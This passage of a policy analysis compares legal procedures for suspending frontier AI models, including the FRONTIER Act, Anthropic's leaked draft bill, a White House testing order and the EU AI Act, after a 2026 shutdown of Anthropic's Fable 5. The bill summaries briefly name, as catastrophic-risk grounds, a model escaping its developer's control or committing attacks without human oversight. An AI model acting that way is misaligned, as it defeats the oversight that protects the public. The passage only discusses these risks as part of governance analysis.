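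The June order probably made OpenAI more willing to cooperate, though OpenAI had better relations with the White House and might have agreed anyway. But OpenAI was responding to a direct request, before the formal early-access scheme existed. The evidence supports the claim that a developer now finds it risky to refuse an informal request from the White House, which is narrower than Spencer Fane's claim. The evidence does not show that every developer must hand over its models for 30 days.

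### How the scheme has worked since August

The public can't judge the formal framework, because the White House has kept it secret. In early August, an official told The Next Web that the framework was finished by the deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The tests and the threshold for coverage are classified, and the government shares them with developers only "as appropriate". The framework itself is not classified, but the White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

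It is therefore unclear whether the government reviewed later models, such as Fable 5.1 in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, under the framework. Officials may have good reasons to hide the tests, since a foreign agency could learn from them which abilities the NSA fears most. They have less reason to hide the procedure. A bank deciding whether to build on a new model would like to know if the government has finished reviewing it, and officials could answer without revealing anything about hacking.

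On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House. They agreed to outside audits, stronger internal controls and a board-level committee to review reports on them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Audits might reveal a problem earlier, but the commitments as reported do not settle what happens when a developer and the government draw different conclusions from an audit.

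### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, does address that question. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to it by helping someone with a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human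 oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

The secretary could act in two stages. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time for that. A final order would need a written finding, would expire after 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding. The secretary would have to explain either order and state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington.

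Lutnick's letter would have failed several of these requirements because he did not explain the security concern in detail or say what would end the restriction. The bill would also have made Anthropic's main argument in June a legal issue, because help with a weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic could have presented its tests of GPT-5.5 and Kimi at the hearing, and officials could have replied with any evidence they had that the technique reached further.

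However, the bill would not have guaranteed a shorter suspension. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days allowed for one provisional order. Anthropic's best chance of a shorter suspension would have been to win the hearing before it finished the repair.

Federal officials might also be able to avoid the bill's limits. The bill would be the only way they could restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", but Lutnick cited military intelligence and emerging technology instead. A later secretary could do the same and argue that the bill's protections did not apply. Congress could rule out that argument by expressly mentioning export controls in the bill.

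Independent auditors would supply some of the evidence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a verification organisation licensed by the government. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. This would give officials a better source than a phone call from a competitor or investor, though they could still take such calls. A new under secretary would license the auditors, write the rules and advise on emergency orders. A forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the bill for giving this official many duties without properly setting up an office to perform them.

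Developers that disobeyed an emergency order would risk fines of up to $10m a day for each violation, and wilful violations would be crimes. The fines alone might not deter them, since one violation lasting 18 days would cost at most $180m, about a day's revenue for Anthropic in the third quarter. The threat of prosecution would probably matter more, as it did in June.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, according to Duball.

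### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 10 June, the day after launching Fable 5, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). Two days later, it received Lutnick's letter. A confidential draft of Anthropic's bill, which Politico published on 16 October, still included that authority but gave the final decision to a judge.

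Under the draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. This threshold is similar to the FRONTIER Act's. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

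The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The omission is less serious because Commerce would already have had to prove a risk to dozens of lives or $1bn of property. It could still matter in a close case, because the judge's written instructions would mention only the harm caused by an order.

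The draft would also weaken the evidence that reaches the court. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act, but they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts they would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. A developer could choose an evaluator that rarely finds problems, and Commerce would then get little help from that evaluator in building its case.

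Both bills would override parts of state AI laws such as California's SB 53, mostly those on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Hashim says only Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is today.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the draft translated the company's earlier proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. He said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new.

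Hashim attributes the draft to a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch" and wants to protect itself. That motive is plausible, and after June Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. But a law written to restrain one commerce secretary would also restrain later ones, who might have much better evidence about a much more dangerous model.

### The European Commission's power to order a recall

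The European Union's AI Act already covers this situation. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone would be about $510m.

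The Commission may demand documents from the provider, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate the model through an API or ask for its source code. An official panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a risk. Before the Commission requests a measure, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. A similar bargain ended the June dispute, but Commerce put Anthropic's commitments in a letter, and outsiders know its terms only in outline.

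These steps suit a risk that develops over weeks better than a sudden one, such as a newly reported jailbreak. The Commission also could not have used its enforcement powers against Fable 5 in June, because they began on 2 August 2026. A provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless the courts grant a request to suspend it.

A European order would be easier to carry out than Lutnick's because it would apply to the European market rather than to people of particular nationalities, but the Commission cannot block a model in the United States.

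### Who decides, on what evidence, how fast and with what appeal

| Procedure | Who decides | Evidence needed | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter of 12 June | Commerce secretary | An assessment that the government did not publish | Immediate, with no end date | None in the letter; a lawsuit is possible |
| Executive order of 2 June | The developer decides about access and release; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Classified tests | Up to 30 days of access before release to partners | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |
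| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A preliminary determination for 45 days, then a written finding | Immediate if the danger leaves no time for notice | Quick hearing, then federal courts |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | A detailed case from Commerce | As fast as the court acts | Presumably the ordinary federal appeal |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Reasons why the measure is necessary, usually after an evaluation | Probably weeks or longer | EU courts |

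The two American bills differ mainly over whether a model stays available during the dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could have taken Fable 5 offline on 12 June and defended the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, Fable 5 would have stayed online that Friday night unless a judge had acted within hours. On the public evidence, Commerce would probably have lost in court, because weaker models could produce the same results. It might have won with secret evidence of a broader jailbreak, if the court had a way to hear it.

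### Acting first or proving first

One argument for a fast emergency power is that nobody can take back a model's answer once an attacker has it, so a court that needs a week to decide may decide too late. Officials may also know things they can't share with the developer, and the developer has a financial reason to play down a risk that falls mostly on other people.

Those who want the government to show proof before it acts can cite what happened in June. Officials gave Anthropic no detailed explanation, acted against only one company and relied on a law written for other purposes. A commerce secretary who can act without evidence could also use that power to settle a political quarrel or to get concessions that Congress never authorised.

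Using the invented figures from the earlier discussion of the decision to pause, leaving the model up at the higher risk costs $7m a day more than pausing it. At the lower risk, pausing costs $11m a day more than leaving the model up. Officials who cannot tell which risk they face should therefore pause only if they think the higher one is at least 61% likely. But if the possible harm were ten times as large, a pause would be worthwhile even at the lower risk, because the expected harm of $20m a day would exceed the $13m daily cost of pausing. People who fear very large disasters therefore tend to favour acting quickly, while those who doubt such disasters want proof first, even when they agree about the jailbreak itself.

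The length of an unreviewed order matters as much as its speed. With the same figures, a mistaken seven-day order wastes $77m, while a 45-day order wastes $495m. A provisional order that lapsed after a week unless a judge extended it would give officials most of the emergency power they say they need. It would also have forced Commerce to show its evidence by 19 June. Neither bill does this, though the FRONTIER Act comes close if its "expedited" hearing is quick. Seven days would be too short for a danger that takes weeks to investigate, but a judge could extend the order.

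### No payment for customers

None of these procedures is known to include compensation for customers who lose access to a model. Anthropic's draft comes closest to addressing their losses, because a judge would have to consider harm to users before granting an order, which might lead to a narrower one. The FRONTIER Act would help customers more after a model is withdrawn, because the order would have an expiry date and published conditions for lifting it.

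That information is worth money. The invented software firm from the contract example loses $6,000 a day without its model and would pay $50,000 to move to a competitor's. If moving restored its sales at once, it would save the firm money only if the shutdown lasted more than about eight days. In June such a firm had to guess how long the shutdown would last, because Lutnick gave no end date. With a 45-day expiry date, the firm would know the longest that order could last, though the secretary could follow it with a final one.

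Public compensation would make officials face a cost they can currently ignore. It could also make them hesitate in a real emergency, and it would give customers an incentive to exaggerate their losses. A modest version could cover only the fees customers had prepaid for the days without service, since those fees are easy to check. In the example, the government would owe the firm $36,000 of its $158,000 loss.
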